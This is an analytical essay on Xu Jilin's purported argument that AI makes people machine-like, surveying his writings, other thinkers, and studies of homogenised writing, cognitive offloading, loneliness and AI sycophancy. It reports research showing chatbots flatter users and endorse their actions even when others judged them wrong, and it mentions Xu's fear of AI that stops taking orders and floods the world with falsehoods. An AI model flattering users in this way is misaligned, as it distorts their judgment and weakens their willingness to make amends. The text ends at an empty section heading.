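# Xu Jilin's argument that the real danger of AI is people becoming like machines

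## Who Xu Jilin is and what he has said about AI

Xu Jilin (许纪霖, born 1957) is a historian of modern Chinese thought at East China Normal University in Shanghai and one of China's best-known public intellectuals. He also writes and speaks about artificial intelligence for a general audience. He is credited with the argument that AI becoming human is less of a danger than AI leading people to think and live like an algorithm, guided by standard answers, efficiency and prediction. The evidence for this attribution is thin, consisting of one essay from September 2026 and a passing remark in a January 2025 interview. A limited search found no text in which Xu explicitly says that people are becoming like machines.

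### A historian of people who think for a living

Xu left secondary school in 1975, when the Cultural Revolution had shut down the university entrance exam, and the state sent him to work in the countryside. He entered university in 1978, after the exam resumed. Sinification's *Xu Jilin on Sexuality, Boredom and Political Apathy Among China’s Youth*, a translated interview with a biographical note, lists him as a professor at the university where he studied and deputy director of its institute for modern Chinese thought and culture. He calls himself a liberal and favours "small government, big society".

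Xu studies what Chinese intellectuals of the past century believed and how they responded to conflicting demands from the state or the market. In their introduction to *Xu Jilin on Traditional Chinese Culture*, David Ownby and Freya Ge write that this work prepared him for a second role from the 2000s on, observing how Chinese thinkers reacted to their country's rise. His main book in English, *Rethinking China's Rise*, collects eight essays from that period, in which he attacks the rejection of universal values and the growing cult of the state. He also accuses the New Left, a camp of Chinese critics of liberal capitalism, of abandoning the people for the state. His Chinese books of 2011 include *How the Enlightenment Was Reborn* and *Readers Stand Up*. The China Story's *Xu Jilin 许纪霖* describes him as a leading exponent of a "third way" between the political extremes.

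Xu, a liberal, has spent decades on whether intellectuals think for themselves or pass on someone else's doctrine. That work is not about technology, but it suggests why he would approach AI by focusing on people, since the same question applies to anyone who uses a chatbot. Xu does not make this connection himself, but the word he relies on when he writes about AI, *zhutixing* (主体性), is common in Chinese debates on enlightenment. English translators usually render it "subjectivity", but he uses it to mean something closer to self-direction, in which a person sets the question, chooses the frame and makes the final decision.

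Xu also tends to judge a period by the kind of person it produces. His recent book on generations, *前浪后浪* (*Waves of the Past and Future*), follows modern Chinese thinkers through upheaval, and in an accompanying interview he discussed the young. He said that at the end of the 1990s he had thought people born in the 1970s and 1980s were a new kind of human being. He now thinks the real break came with those born after 1990, whom he called "a generation of Epicureans, living for themselves". He sees their lives as a series of fragments, each bringing brief satisfaction and then boredom. In the second part of the interview, *Xu Jilin on China’s Intellectuals and the Rise of the Private Sphere*, he quoted a friend's advice, "Have grand ideals, but do small things", and placed his hope for the future mainly in private life.

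Sinification's editor had not read the book but assumed that such conclusions rest mainly on anecdote and personal experience, because representative surveys on even mildly sensitive questions are hard to run in China. The same caution applies to Xu's writing about AI, because his main evidence is his own year of using it.

### Before September 2026

In September 2026, Xu wrote that two years earlier his discussion of AI had stayed at the level of ideas. He had asked how great a revolution AI was in human history, whether it would replace human labour, and whether it was a blessing or a curse for civilisation. He added that at that time he still counted as a clear-headed onlooker (清醒的旁观者).

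That would put the onlooker phase around the autumn of 2024. The date is uncertain because later in the same essay he says he has used AI for two years, so he was probably already using it during that phase. The talks or articles he refers to have not been found. If he did say that people are turning into machines, this is a likely period for it, because the claim would answer the kind of broad questions he lists. But that is a guess, and it is still unknown when he first made the claim or how often he has repeated it.

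Xu's only dated remark about AI from before the essay is a minor one, in the interview about young people that the Tencent Research Institute, the research arm of the Chinese internet company, published on 22 January 2025. When asked whether China had become a society of low desire, Xu replied that desire had merely found more outlets. He said that keeping pets, the culture of animation, comics and games, and chatting with AI now meet needs that once depended on romantic love. Elsewhere in the interview, he listed virtual reality as a source of superficial emotional satisfaction.

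So in early 2025 Xu saw AI as one comfort among several, on a par with a cat. He already worried about people who live on the surface and thought that technology encouraged the habit, but he did not describe them as machine-like. If anything, his complaint was the opposite, since he described young people as ruled by passing moods, which algorithms don't have.

Censors took the interview down shortly after it appeared, according to Reading the China Dream's *Xu Jilin on Chinese Young People and Grand Narratives* (2025). At least one of his published conversations survives partly because foreign translators kept it, and others may have been lost, so gaps in the record are weak evidence about what he has said.

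### The essay of 11 September 2026

The main document, Xu's (2026) *AI送给今年教师节的最好礼物* ("The best gift AI has given this year's Teachers' Day"), is cheerful. It appeared on the Shanghai news platform Shangguan News (上观新闻) the day after China's Teachers' Day and describes his year of "dancing" with AI. Xu opens by calling AI the third great revolution (第三次大革命) in the history of human civilisation, without saying what the first two were, and calls his own generation very lucky to be living through it. He then says that since nobody can beat AI, one had better run to meet it.

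Xu says the biggest change of the past year is that he went from only talking about AI to using it, and then found he could no longer do without it (离不开AI). He has tried several Chinese large language models and uses Doubao (豆包), ByteDance's AI assistant, the most.

Xu mostly describes using AI for a professor's routine work. For a new course on the inner world of modern Chinese intellectuals, he installed two open-source add-ons in Doubao. He had Doubao sort his own papers, reading lists, video links and historical photographs into a structured guide to the course. The first add-on turned this material into a page-by-page outline for the lectures, and the second turned the outline into web-page slides. Xu then checked the slides one by one. He has learned to set the number of slides in advance and forbid additions, because otherwise the program pads the lecture with material of its own,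 which he calls "correct nonsense" (正确的废话).

Xu also uses Doubao to make the posters for his two livestreams a month, which his graduate students used to make. When publishers send him more books than he can read, he has AI summarize each one's main claims and framework, then decides which to read properly. He insists on doing that reading himself because a summary loses the details.

Xu also uses AI for more than chores. After seeing Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey* twice, he had a long conversation with AI about its Odysseus, who is burdened by guilt, while Homer's is cunning and full of worldly appetite. They discussed whether the film's hero is closer to Oedipus, to Max Weber's politician who answers for the consequences of his actions, or to an existentialist figure. Xu studies Chinese thought and says he knows only the basics of Western thought. He asks where, even in a university,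 he would find a conversation partner who knows everything, is always available and never loses patience. He also relies on AI this way when preparing to guide study tours in places outside his field, such as Egypt and the Balkans.

Xu argues that AI cannot beat a specialist historian in the historian's own field, however strong it gets. The specialist has his own sources, views and frameworks, while AI is like a general practitioner who must refer hard cases to others. Xu offers no test of this claim, and his own example supports a more modest one. When he puts a historical thesis to AI, the response is that the thesis is widely accepted but newer views exist, with references. He then decides whether to adopt those views, which is a real role but a narrower one than outperforming AI.

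### What became of the onlooker's questions

The essay can be read as a set of answers to the three questions Xu asked two years earlier. He now asserts the scale of the revolution instead of asking about it. On labour, he writes from his own experience that AI has not replaced him and has made him more efficient and widened his view, though he admits that writing with AI is often no faster than writing alone. He thinks people who refuse to use it will be left behind.

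His answer to the third question, whether AI is a blessing or a curse for civilisation, matters most for the argument linked to his name. He says it depends on the user. For someone with a mind of their own, AI is the best of partners, and for someone without one it is "the deepest ditch" (最深的沟).

He comes closest to the claim about machines in the second of three maxims near the end: 人要做架构师，不做传声筒 ("people should be architects, not mouthpieces"). He explains that AI gives standard answers, which have nothing distinctive about them, and that anything distinctive has to come from a human being. A mouthpiece is a device that passes on what others put into it, so the image is close to that of a person who has become a machine.

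The maxim, however, is advice to individuals, not a claim that people in general are changing. Xu also doesn't rank this danger above the others, which he would have to do to call it "the real danger." Much of the influence he describes runs from the user to AI, with silly questions getting silly replies and mediocre users getting mediocre work. He describes AI's influence on people mainly when he warns that it flatters them, and that a user without self-direction will race off the wrong way with it.

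### A phrase with other owners

Other people have said the missing sentence. On 3 November 2026, less than two months after the essay, China's premier Li Qiang opened the World Internet Conference summit in Wuzhen and said that 机器越来越像人，而人却越来越像机器 (machines are growing more and more like people, while people are growing more and more like machines). Liu Xiaoqing (2026), in *“机器像人、人像机器”戳中了什么*, a commentary in the newspaper *Zhejiang Daily* on why the line resonated, took it as a warning about the loss of *zhutixing*, the same word Xu uses.

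Liu does not mention Xu, but does cite another professor at East China Normal University, Liu Qing (刘擎), who gave a talk called "Technological civilisation and the twilight of human nature". Liu Qing describes a "sub-humanity" (亚人类) that keeps the human form and human intelligence but steadily loses the ability to reflect rationally and to perceive the world through the body. This is closer to the claim than anything in Xu's essay, because it describes a change in people at large and treats it as a loss. Xu and Liu Qing work on similar subjects at the same university, and a premier has repeated the line in public, so a listener could easily credit it to the wrong person. Xu may also have used it in a talk that left no transcript. His essay does supply much of the reasoning that would support the line, beginning with his account of what AI is.

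## How people become like machines, and what they would lose

Most of the reasoning that could lead to the claim is in two texts by Xu. One is the essay of September 2026. The other is a conversation with Liu Qing about *Nexus*, a book on information networks by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and dates from when Xu was, by his own account, still an onlooker. Chen Xi (2024) reported the conversation in *我们重新来到奥本海默时刻* ("We are back at the Oppenheimer moment") for the newspaper *Modern Express* on 22 September 2024. Xu had therefore commented on AI before the interview of January 2025, and he was much gloomier in the conversation than in the interview.

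Put together, the two texts give an argument of six steps, and Xu leaves the last two unstated:

1. AI compresses what people already know and returns it as standard answers, which have no individuality (the 2026 essay).
2. AI also flatters its users and tells them what they want to hear (both texts).
3. A person who leans on it stops asking good questions, building frameworks and checking the result (the 2026 essay, as a warning to careless users).
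4. That person becomes a mouthpiece for standard answers (the 2026 essay), under the control of something that looked like a servant (the 2024 conversation).
5. A mouthpiece of this kind thinks and lives as an algorithm does, and people in general are going this way (unstated).
6. This is a worse danger than machines becoming human (unstated).

Xu's claim is striking only because of two steps he leaves unstated, and they are hard to fill in from what he has written. Living by efficiency and prediction involves much more than a habit of passing on borrowed opinions. An official may paste standard answers into reports all day and still be impulsive, superstitious and in love. A warning to careless users is also not evidence of how many there are.

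Xu's ranking of the dangers is harder to defend, because in 2024 he dwelt on the fear that it plays down. Chen reports him saying that links used to run between people and the societies they built, but that advanced AI lets countless computers link to one another and form a world without people. He feared that silicon-based life would colonise the carbon-based human world by releasing false information that nobody could tell from the truth, though it would not have bothered him if the two worlds had simply existed in parallel. He said that the law can require a watermark on whatever AI creates, but that this does not help once AI stops taking orders.

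One remark in the conversation does put the human side first. Xu said the real question (真正的问题) about this non-biological network is how human beings connect with it. But he was asking a question, not describing what people have become.

### The top student

After two years of using AI, Xu's overall judgement is that it is a great *xueba* (学霸), Chinese slang for a student who comes top in everything. Top students excel at compressing and distilling existing knowledge and reproducing it quickly, and Xu thinks AI has taken this ability to its limit. The comparison fits the training of large language models fairly well. Engineers adjust a model until it predicts a vast body of text, which it can do only by capturing regularities in the text instead of storing it word for word. Xu adds that AI works from set patterns formed by algorithms, probability and reasoning, and that these are good enough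 for routine official documents.

Xu compares AI to top students, whose answers are well formed but have no personality (个性). Top students also love to show off, which is how he explains the padding in his lecture slides. By his account, the blandness comes partly from the user, because a person can force some personality out of AI by questioning it persistently, making demands and putting up with the friction. A user who brings an unusual question and framework gets the best the system can do.

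Xu writes that top students do not become masters (学霸成不了大师) because he sees innovation as having two stages. Nobody creates from nothing, so an innovator first climbs onto the shoulders of giants by compressing and distilling other people's wisdom, and then goes one step higher. In Xu's view, AI can help with the climb, but people have to take the further step themselves. He bases this on his impression from using AI and doesn't argue that a machine could never take that step. He also doesn't specify what the step consists of.

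Xu also warns that AI can be a bad friend. Sometimes it hallucinates, presenting made-up things as fact. More often it behaves like a *tiangou* (舔狗, "licking dog"), slang for someone who fawns on another person. Xu thinks this is easy to fix, because AI adjusts as soon as the user corrects it. But a system that accepts every correction will also accept wrong ones, so his remedy works only for users who already know what is right.

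Standard answers and flattery would also affect people differently. If everyone adopts the same standard answers, people grow alike, which does resemble becoming machines. Flattery reinforces each user's own opinions, so someone with eccentric views would become more eccentric. People would lose their self-direction either way, but only standard answers would make them machine-like. Flattery is the danger Xu describes in both texts, but it gives weaker support to the claim that people are becoming like machines.

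### What Xu keeps for people

Xu discusses originality first, locating it in the question, the framework, the angle of approach and, for a scholar, sources that nobody else has. AI lacks originality because it works from what people have already written. People lose it when they give AI a title and accept whatever comes back. Xu says that before setting AI to work, people should at least know what they don't want, or they can only wait for AI to lead them into the ditch. Preferably, they should also know what they do want, which is the closest he comes to defining self-direction: 想要什么，这是你的主体性 ("what you want is your self-direction").

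His own practice is looser than that. He tells teachers that AI is strong at the structure and logic of a lecture, and that they can safely leave these to it while they work on the content. The add-on he uses arranges a lecture in a set order of background, tension, method, evidence and close. When he prepares to guide a tour of Egypt or the Balkans, AI drafts a framework first, and he then reads along its lines, elaborates and adds comparisons with Chinese history. Xu seems to keep control of the framework where he has something new to say and to borrow one elsewhere. That is sensible, but it means his self-direction is strongest in the field he has spent his life on.

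Xu argues that people should keep the final say when they use AI to make judgments. He compares AI to the video assistant referee at the World Cup, who reviews replays and advises the referee on the pitch. The referee looks at the replay, combines it with what he saw himself and gives the final ruling. In the same way, AI can point a historian to newer views, and the historian decides whether to accept them. Xu's reason is that AI sometimes hallucinates, and a person who relies on it blindly will follow it into error. He doesn't claim here that machines are incapable of judging.

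The comparison works because the referee was at the match and can check the replay against what he saw. Xu can check AI's answers against his own knowledge when the subject is modern China, but much less when he asks about Odysseus or the Balkans. He can then only trust the answer or go and read. People who stopped learning about things for themselves could lose their judgment while keeping the right to decide, because they would have no knowledge of their own to add to what AI told them.

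Xu doesn't discuss emotion in the essay, but he does in the 2024 conversation. In Chen's report, he compares intimacy to opening a blind box, a sealed package whose buyer doesn't know which toy is inside. Love comes from mystery and unpredictability, he says, and understanding each other drives people apart. He thinks people with a robot companion are not so much infatuated with it as dependent on a slave that always tries to please them. He applies Hegel's dialectic of master and slave, in which the master comes to depend on the slave's service. Xu says the human looks like the master, but the robot controls him once he can't do without it.

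Liu Qing drew a different lesson from Hegel in the same conversation. He said a slave's recognition is complete but worthless, because the master can't tell whether it is heartfelt or comes from the slave's position. In love, praise, tenderness and even obedience have value only when they come from a person with free will. On Liu's account, better design will not help unless the machine becomes free. Xu objects that the companion is predictable and eager to please, but a company could presumably build one that sulks, keeps secrets and sometimes refuses, which would weaken his argument. But Xu's argument better explains the harm to the person, since dependence can grow whether or not the machine has free will.

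Two years later Xu used the same word, 离不开 ("can't do without"), to describe his own reliance on AI. He adds in the essay that AI is no longer an external tool but an extension of the body, so people are quietly turning into cyborgs. At his talks he asks the audience whether they would rather live without phones and AI or lose a little finger. He reports that they hesitate, and then many choose to lose the finger.

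AI controls both these people and Xu himself by the test he proposed in 2024. In the essay, he uses a milder test without mentioning the change. Under this test, dependence does no harm as long as the person keeps a mind of their own and makes the final decision. Xu could fairly say that needing a research assistant is different from needing a lover, but he describes the assistant as a flatterer too.

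The closest text on moral agency, the capacity to tell right from wrong and act on it, is an interview with Xu that was not about AI. Guo Jing (2010) conducted it for the newspaper *Qilu Evening News*, under the title *改革要大胆实验谨慎推广* ("Reform should experiment boldly and spread with caution"). Xu recalled a national survey from about 2006 in which nearly 70% of respondents said they often felt that some things have no right or wrong. He complained that schools taught civic morality as theory and gave pupils no room to practise it. His example of practice was the crowd of more than 100,000 who went of their own accord to lay flowers after a fire in Shanghai. He thought that moral knowledge without practice easily turns into hypocrisy. If so, a person who let a chatbot settle every moral question would get correct answers but no practice, though Xu did not extend his argument to AI in the interview.

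### Writing with AI

Xu's method for writing articles shows how he thinks a person can use AI heavily and stay in charge. He used to have AI check an article only after he had finished it. Now he calls himself the chief designer and architect, and the work runs as follows:

1. He sets the theme and lets AI answer first, to get ideas.
2. He builds the framework he needs, in as much detail as possible, to limit what AI can write.
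3. If necessary he supplies material that only he has, and AI writes a first draft.
4. He revises repeatedly, strips out the "AI flavour" (AI味) and makes AI redo the parts that lack depth. He then gives his revised text to at least two large language models, which check the facts and the wording.

Xu chooses the theme and framework, provides the special material and judges each draft himself. AI does the brainstorming, most of the drafting and the proofreading. For Xu, the thinking is mostly in planning the structure, though many writers would object that it happens while composing the sentences.

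The riskiest stage is the start, when AI answers before the writer has a framework, because a first answer can shape everything after it. Xu allows this for writers who haven't yet thought the matter through, provided that the final framework is their own, but it is unclear how they would know whether it is. His advice to work out beforehand what one doesn't want is probably a better safeguard. The final check has a smaller weakness, since two models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

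Xu admits that this method is not much faster than writing alone and sometimes takes longer. He gains breadth, since AI has distilled almost everything people know about the subject, and no single author can match that. The admission supports his argument more than he seems to notice. Many people use AI to save time. If the careful method saves none, anyone with a deadline has a reason to skip the framework and the revisions, and just give AI a title and accept what it produces. People could become mouthpieces this way without being stupid or lazy. A senior professor can more easily find time for the slow method than a student with three essays due.

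Xu condenses his advice into three rules for using AI well, none of which suggests using it less. The first is that questions matter more than answers, because AI will not raise a person who asks poor questions to a higher level. The second is that people should be architects, not mouthpieces. The third is that a person must strike the last hammer blow (最后一锤). People may cooperate with AI, but they also compete with it for control, and they must keep that control.

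### Others who make the claim

The claim predates all of these texts. In 2015 the website Edge asked a group of contributors about thinking machines. Joichi Ito, in *Beyond "The Uncanny Valley"*, found it paradoxical that educational systems were pushing children to think like computers while machines were coming to behave more like humans. Haim Harari (2015), in *Thinking about People Who Think like Machines*, doubted that a world controlled by thinking machines was a valid fear.

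Ito's remark about schools helps explain Xu's favourite image, AI as a top student. Exams were producing top students before AI existed, so Xu is comparing AI to a familiar kind of person. If reproducing standard answers is machine-like, schools were producing machine-like people long before Doubao. Xu doesn't make this point about AI, though it would fit his 2010 complaint about schools that pour moral theory into students.

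In *Becoming AI*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Matt Jones (2025) says explicitly what Xu leaves unstated, that perhaps the greater threat is people becoming more like AI, "more optimised, machinic, patterned, predictable". His mechanism is different from Xu's. AI handles patterns of words without sharing a human form of life, so it can't really engage with people on their terms, and people who want to deal with it fluently have to adapt to its terms. Jones compares this with how the Romans assimilated conquered peoples through roads, language, law and commerce. People have adjusted their speech to machines for decades, first with menu options and now with prompts, and he likens prompting to learning a new administrative language.

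Xu and Jones interpret prompting in opposite ways. When Xu tells AI how many slides to make and not to add anything, he thinks he is keeping it subordinate to him, while Jones would take the same instructions as a sign that Xu has learned to talk to a machine. They could both be right, since a prompt can carry out the writer's plan and still train the writer to plan in a form that suits the machine.

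Jones and Xu also differ about the body. Jones counts brain implants as an extreme form of assimilation, and places fitness trackers and smart glasses halfway between implants and everyday apps. He recommends digital detox and less distracting devices, whereas Xu describes the coming of the cyborg without regret. But their ideals are similar. Jones wants AI to be like a violin, which has its own structure but needs a musician to bring emotion and context, and Xu's architect relates to his tools in much the same way.

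Zheng Yongnian, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is far more alarmed than Xu. Zheng (2026), in *AI时代，我们正经历前所未有的人文危机* ("In the age of AI, we are living through an unprecedented crisis of the humanities"), argues that AI is redefining what a human being is. In the West, he says, people did this themselves through Greek philosophy, medieval Christianity and the Enlightenment, with long disputes and even wars. Now something people made is doing it, and he says nobody argues because everyone is happily using ChatGPT and DeepSeek. If everyone drew their knowledge from one model through brain-computer interfaces, he writes, each would be a terminal, an empty shell, "a breathing USB stick", and therefore a robot rather than a person. Zheng is directly claiming that people could become like machines, although he ties this to a technology that hardly anyone uses.

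Zheng also credits people with a capacity for meaning, which Xu's two texts on AI leave out. He thinks technology can't settle why people live or what beauty and goodness are. He would leave these questions to people, along with morality and religion, and give machines the data, the calculation and the summing up of experience. He says AI has no judgment and can only execute, whereas Xu argues only that a person should make the final decision.

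Zheng's remarks about the young are harder for Xu to answer. Zheng warns that if people rely on AI from the beginning, an outside intelligence may replace their own before it can form, because their brains never went through the full training from not knowing to knowing. Xu's remedy assumes that this training has already happened. He had read for decades before he opened Doubao, so he has frameworks to impose on it. A first-year student who hears that people should be architects may not have any frameworks yet. Xu advises such a student to ask better questions but doesn't explain how to learn to ask them without first struggling through some answers.

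The two also disagree about who is responsible. Xu thinks almost everything depends on whether users have minds of their own, and that those who don't will be led astray. Zheng says a few companies control the technology. He describes their monopoly as a kind of suction, in which a system grows stronger as more people use it, and people find it harder to leave as they come to depend on it. Xu's three rules don't address this problem, because asking Doubao good questions strengthens its owner as much as asking it bad ones.

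## What studies show about AI's effect on how people think

Xu's evidence about users comes from his year of using AI and from audiences who would rather lose a finger than their phones. Researchers have tested some of what he describes by giving AI to some people and not others, or by taking it away for a while. They have studied whether people who use AI write and speak more alike, whether they think and remember less, whether flattery from AI makes their judgment worse, and whether AI takes the place of other people.

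### Writing and speaking alike

Xu's method for writing an article starts with letting AI answer first, and one experiment comes close to testing that step. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one opening idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had had help. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories by people who worked alone. Usefulness meant suitability for the audience and the chance of becoming a book. Writers who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing.

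Doshi and Hauser then used a numerical representation of each story's meaning to measure how close it came to the average of its group. Access to one AI idea moved a story towards the average by about 11% of the range they found among unaided stories, and access to five ideas by about 9%. Writers with access to AI ideas did better individually, but their stories were more alike. The shift was modest enough that a reader of six stories would hardly notice it, and it appears only when someone compares hundreds. Since each person wrote a single story, the experiment can't show whether the shift would last without AI.

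The way people use AI also matters. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), an analysis of 6,875 essays, found that AI help raised their quality and made their structure more alike. But on one of its six measures, depth of argument, essays became more alike when the prompt was minimal or handed the work over to AI, and more varied when the prompt was "structural". This supports Xu's advice to be an architect, at least on that measure. Despite its title, the study compared essays rather than students' thinking, and students can hand in similar essays without thinking alike.

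AI rewriting seems to weaken personal style more than content. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) tested whether software could still identify a text's author after an AI assistant had rewritten it. Rewriting removed much of the evidence of authorship from messages between people, but much less from writing whose topic helped identify the author. Sourati and colleagues found a similar pattern in 880,000 texts, which became simpler and more uniform while their core content stayed the same, according to a summary in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). Xu is probably right to spend time removing the "AI flavour" from his drafts.

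A writer can paste in AI's words without adopting them, so speech is a better test of whether people themselves change. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted talk for words that ChatGPT overuses. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, people said "delve" about 44% more often than estimated between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically credible for only 13.

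"Delve" later fell to 15% below the estimate, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. The fall began around when many people learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. If speakers used it less for that reason, they were exercising the kind of control that Xu wants people to keep. But newer models also use the word less, so speakers may still have been copying AI.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, so the influence lasted at least a few minutes after the conversation. People also pick up words from one another,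 and this isn't usually seen as becoming like a machine. But hundreds of millions of people now talk to a few companies' models, so the same habits can spread to many people at once.

### Letting AI do the thinking

The most famous study of cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, is also one of the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity across the brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects persisted when they later wrote unaided, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people remained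 for that last session.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency. They also doubt that others could reproduce the analyses. Even without these faults, weaker brain activity during the task would be hard to interpret, because people do less when a tool does more. Xu's concern is whether people can still do the work afterwards, and 18 people are too few to settle that.

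Surveys have larger samples but can't separate cause from effect. *PAUSE* cites a study by Gerlich of 666 people, in which heavier users of AI scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. Gerlich attributes the link to offloading thinking to AI. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* cites a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and colleagues. Students who used AI routinely because they trusted it reported less reflection and less need to understand. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that delegating weakens students' skills, which leads them to delegate more. Students who never liked to reflect may also have been the first to delegate.

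The strongest evidence of lost learning comes from records of what students did rather than from self-reports. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions, over ten years, with tutoring software that adjusts exercises to the student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them. They later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. This supports Zheng's worry about people who rely on AI before they have learned to manage without it. The harm seems to come from skipping practice, so the finding doesn't show that using AI always harms learning. A chatbot that withheld the answer and made students work it out could well improve their learning.

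*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) measured how far people feel that a text is their own, which is close to Xu's idea of self-direction. In the study, 176 people wrote an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions. With AI, their sense of ownership fell by 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. Mental effort fell by about 0.9 points, and the quality of the writing hardly changed. The tasks may explain some of the loss of ownership, since an email to a colleague is more personal than a proposal.

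Half of the participants received AI suggestions that imitated their own style. Their sense of ownership recovered by about 0.43 points, but they also used more of the AI's text. People can feel more ownership of a text while contributing less to it. This complicates Xu's method, which relies on writers knowing whether a framework is their own.

### Flattery and judgment

Experiments on sycophancy, AI's tendency to agree with and flatter its users, have produced some of the clearest effects. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where readers had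 voted against the poster.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed it. Those with the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel, read a reply and then wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. One of these experiments also found that flattery worked just as well when people knew it came from AI.

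These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary flattery. According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the opposing chatbot to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from people becoming more contrite after being scolded. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people tended to take neutral replies as approval.

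Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, did include a neutral chatbot, from which they removed any validating language. They assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot, for three weeks. The flattered group became slightly less satisfied with their real social life than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent as much time with other people as before and were no less humble about their own opinions. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these results suggest that flattery does less harm to judgment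 when compared with a neutral chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles and choose one to continue with. About 55% chose the flattering AI, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. This weakens Xu's remedy of correcting AI when it flatters, because users who enjoy being agreed with have little reason to correct it. They also may not notice the flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering chatbot objective or fair.

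### Loneliness and company

Xu warns about dependence on robot companions, but the most recent large survey on AI companionship measured loneliness instead. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on the survey, in which Gallup polled more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has not replaced friends for most of them, though those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

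The survey can't show that AI friends make people lonely, and Gallup's researchers say so. Lonely people may turn to AI because they have nobody else to talk to. Something else could also cause both the loneliness and the AI use, such as moving to a new town, or having no trusted adult outside the family, which the survey linked to having no friends of any kind. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or decide at random who uses AI.

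Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, but studied general-purpose assistants instead of AI friends. They asked 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom had used it mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Those who went without for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

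The result applies more to Xu's own routine than to his warning about robot lovers. Using Doubao to make his livestream posters saves everyone some work, but it removes a reason for him and his graduate students to talk.

Giving up AI did not change participants' mood, general well-being or the hours they worked. Two weeks after the trial, they were still less lonely than the comparison group and also rated their competence and autonomy higher. But a fifth of the participants dropped out before the trial ended, and more of the dropouts came from the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this statistically. However, they could recruit only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and heavily dependent users may well have refused.

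### Which parts of Xu's claim the studies reach

The evidence is strongest on Xu's complaint about standard answers, because researchers can count words and compare texts. It is weaker on self-direction, where researchers rely mostly on people's own ratings of autonomy or ownership. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon's work on personalised suggestions shows that such ratings can rise while AI does more of the writing. A better measure might be whether people's choices become easier to predict after years of using AI, but the longest of these experiments lasted only a few weeks.

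Meaning is even harder to measure. Well-being questionnaires record how people feel about their lives, but someone who got every ambition from a chatbot might still feel content. Experiments on essays and quarrels also can't show whether people have begun to put efficiency first in their lives, for example by choosing friends or hobbies for what they can get out of them.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to Xu's readers. The experiments on flattery and on giving up AI used American adults, most of whom grew up without chatbots. Xu's readers are Chinese, and many of them teach students who have had AI since school. Six days after his essay appeared, the *Beijing News* published *大学要尽其所能，防止学生被AI“殖民”* (2026) ("Universities must do all they can to stop AI from 'colonising' students"), an interview with Zhang Taofu, who runs a school of international communication at Fudan University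 in Shanghai. Zhang said that people may be growing more and more like machines, and that he expects a small group to steer AI and most people to trail behind it. His interviewer cited a survey in which nearly 80% of China's new university students used AI habitually, but that figure doesn't show how many of them have become mouthpieces.

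## Objections to the argument and possible replies

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply in Chinese to Xu's essay. The important objections come from people writing about other subjects, and Xu himself has not made several of the best replies to them.

### People who never lived by the ideal

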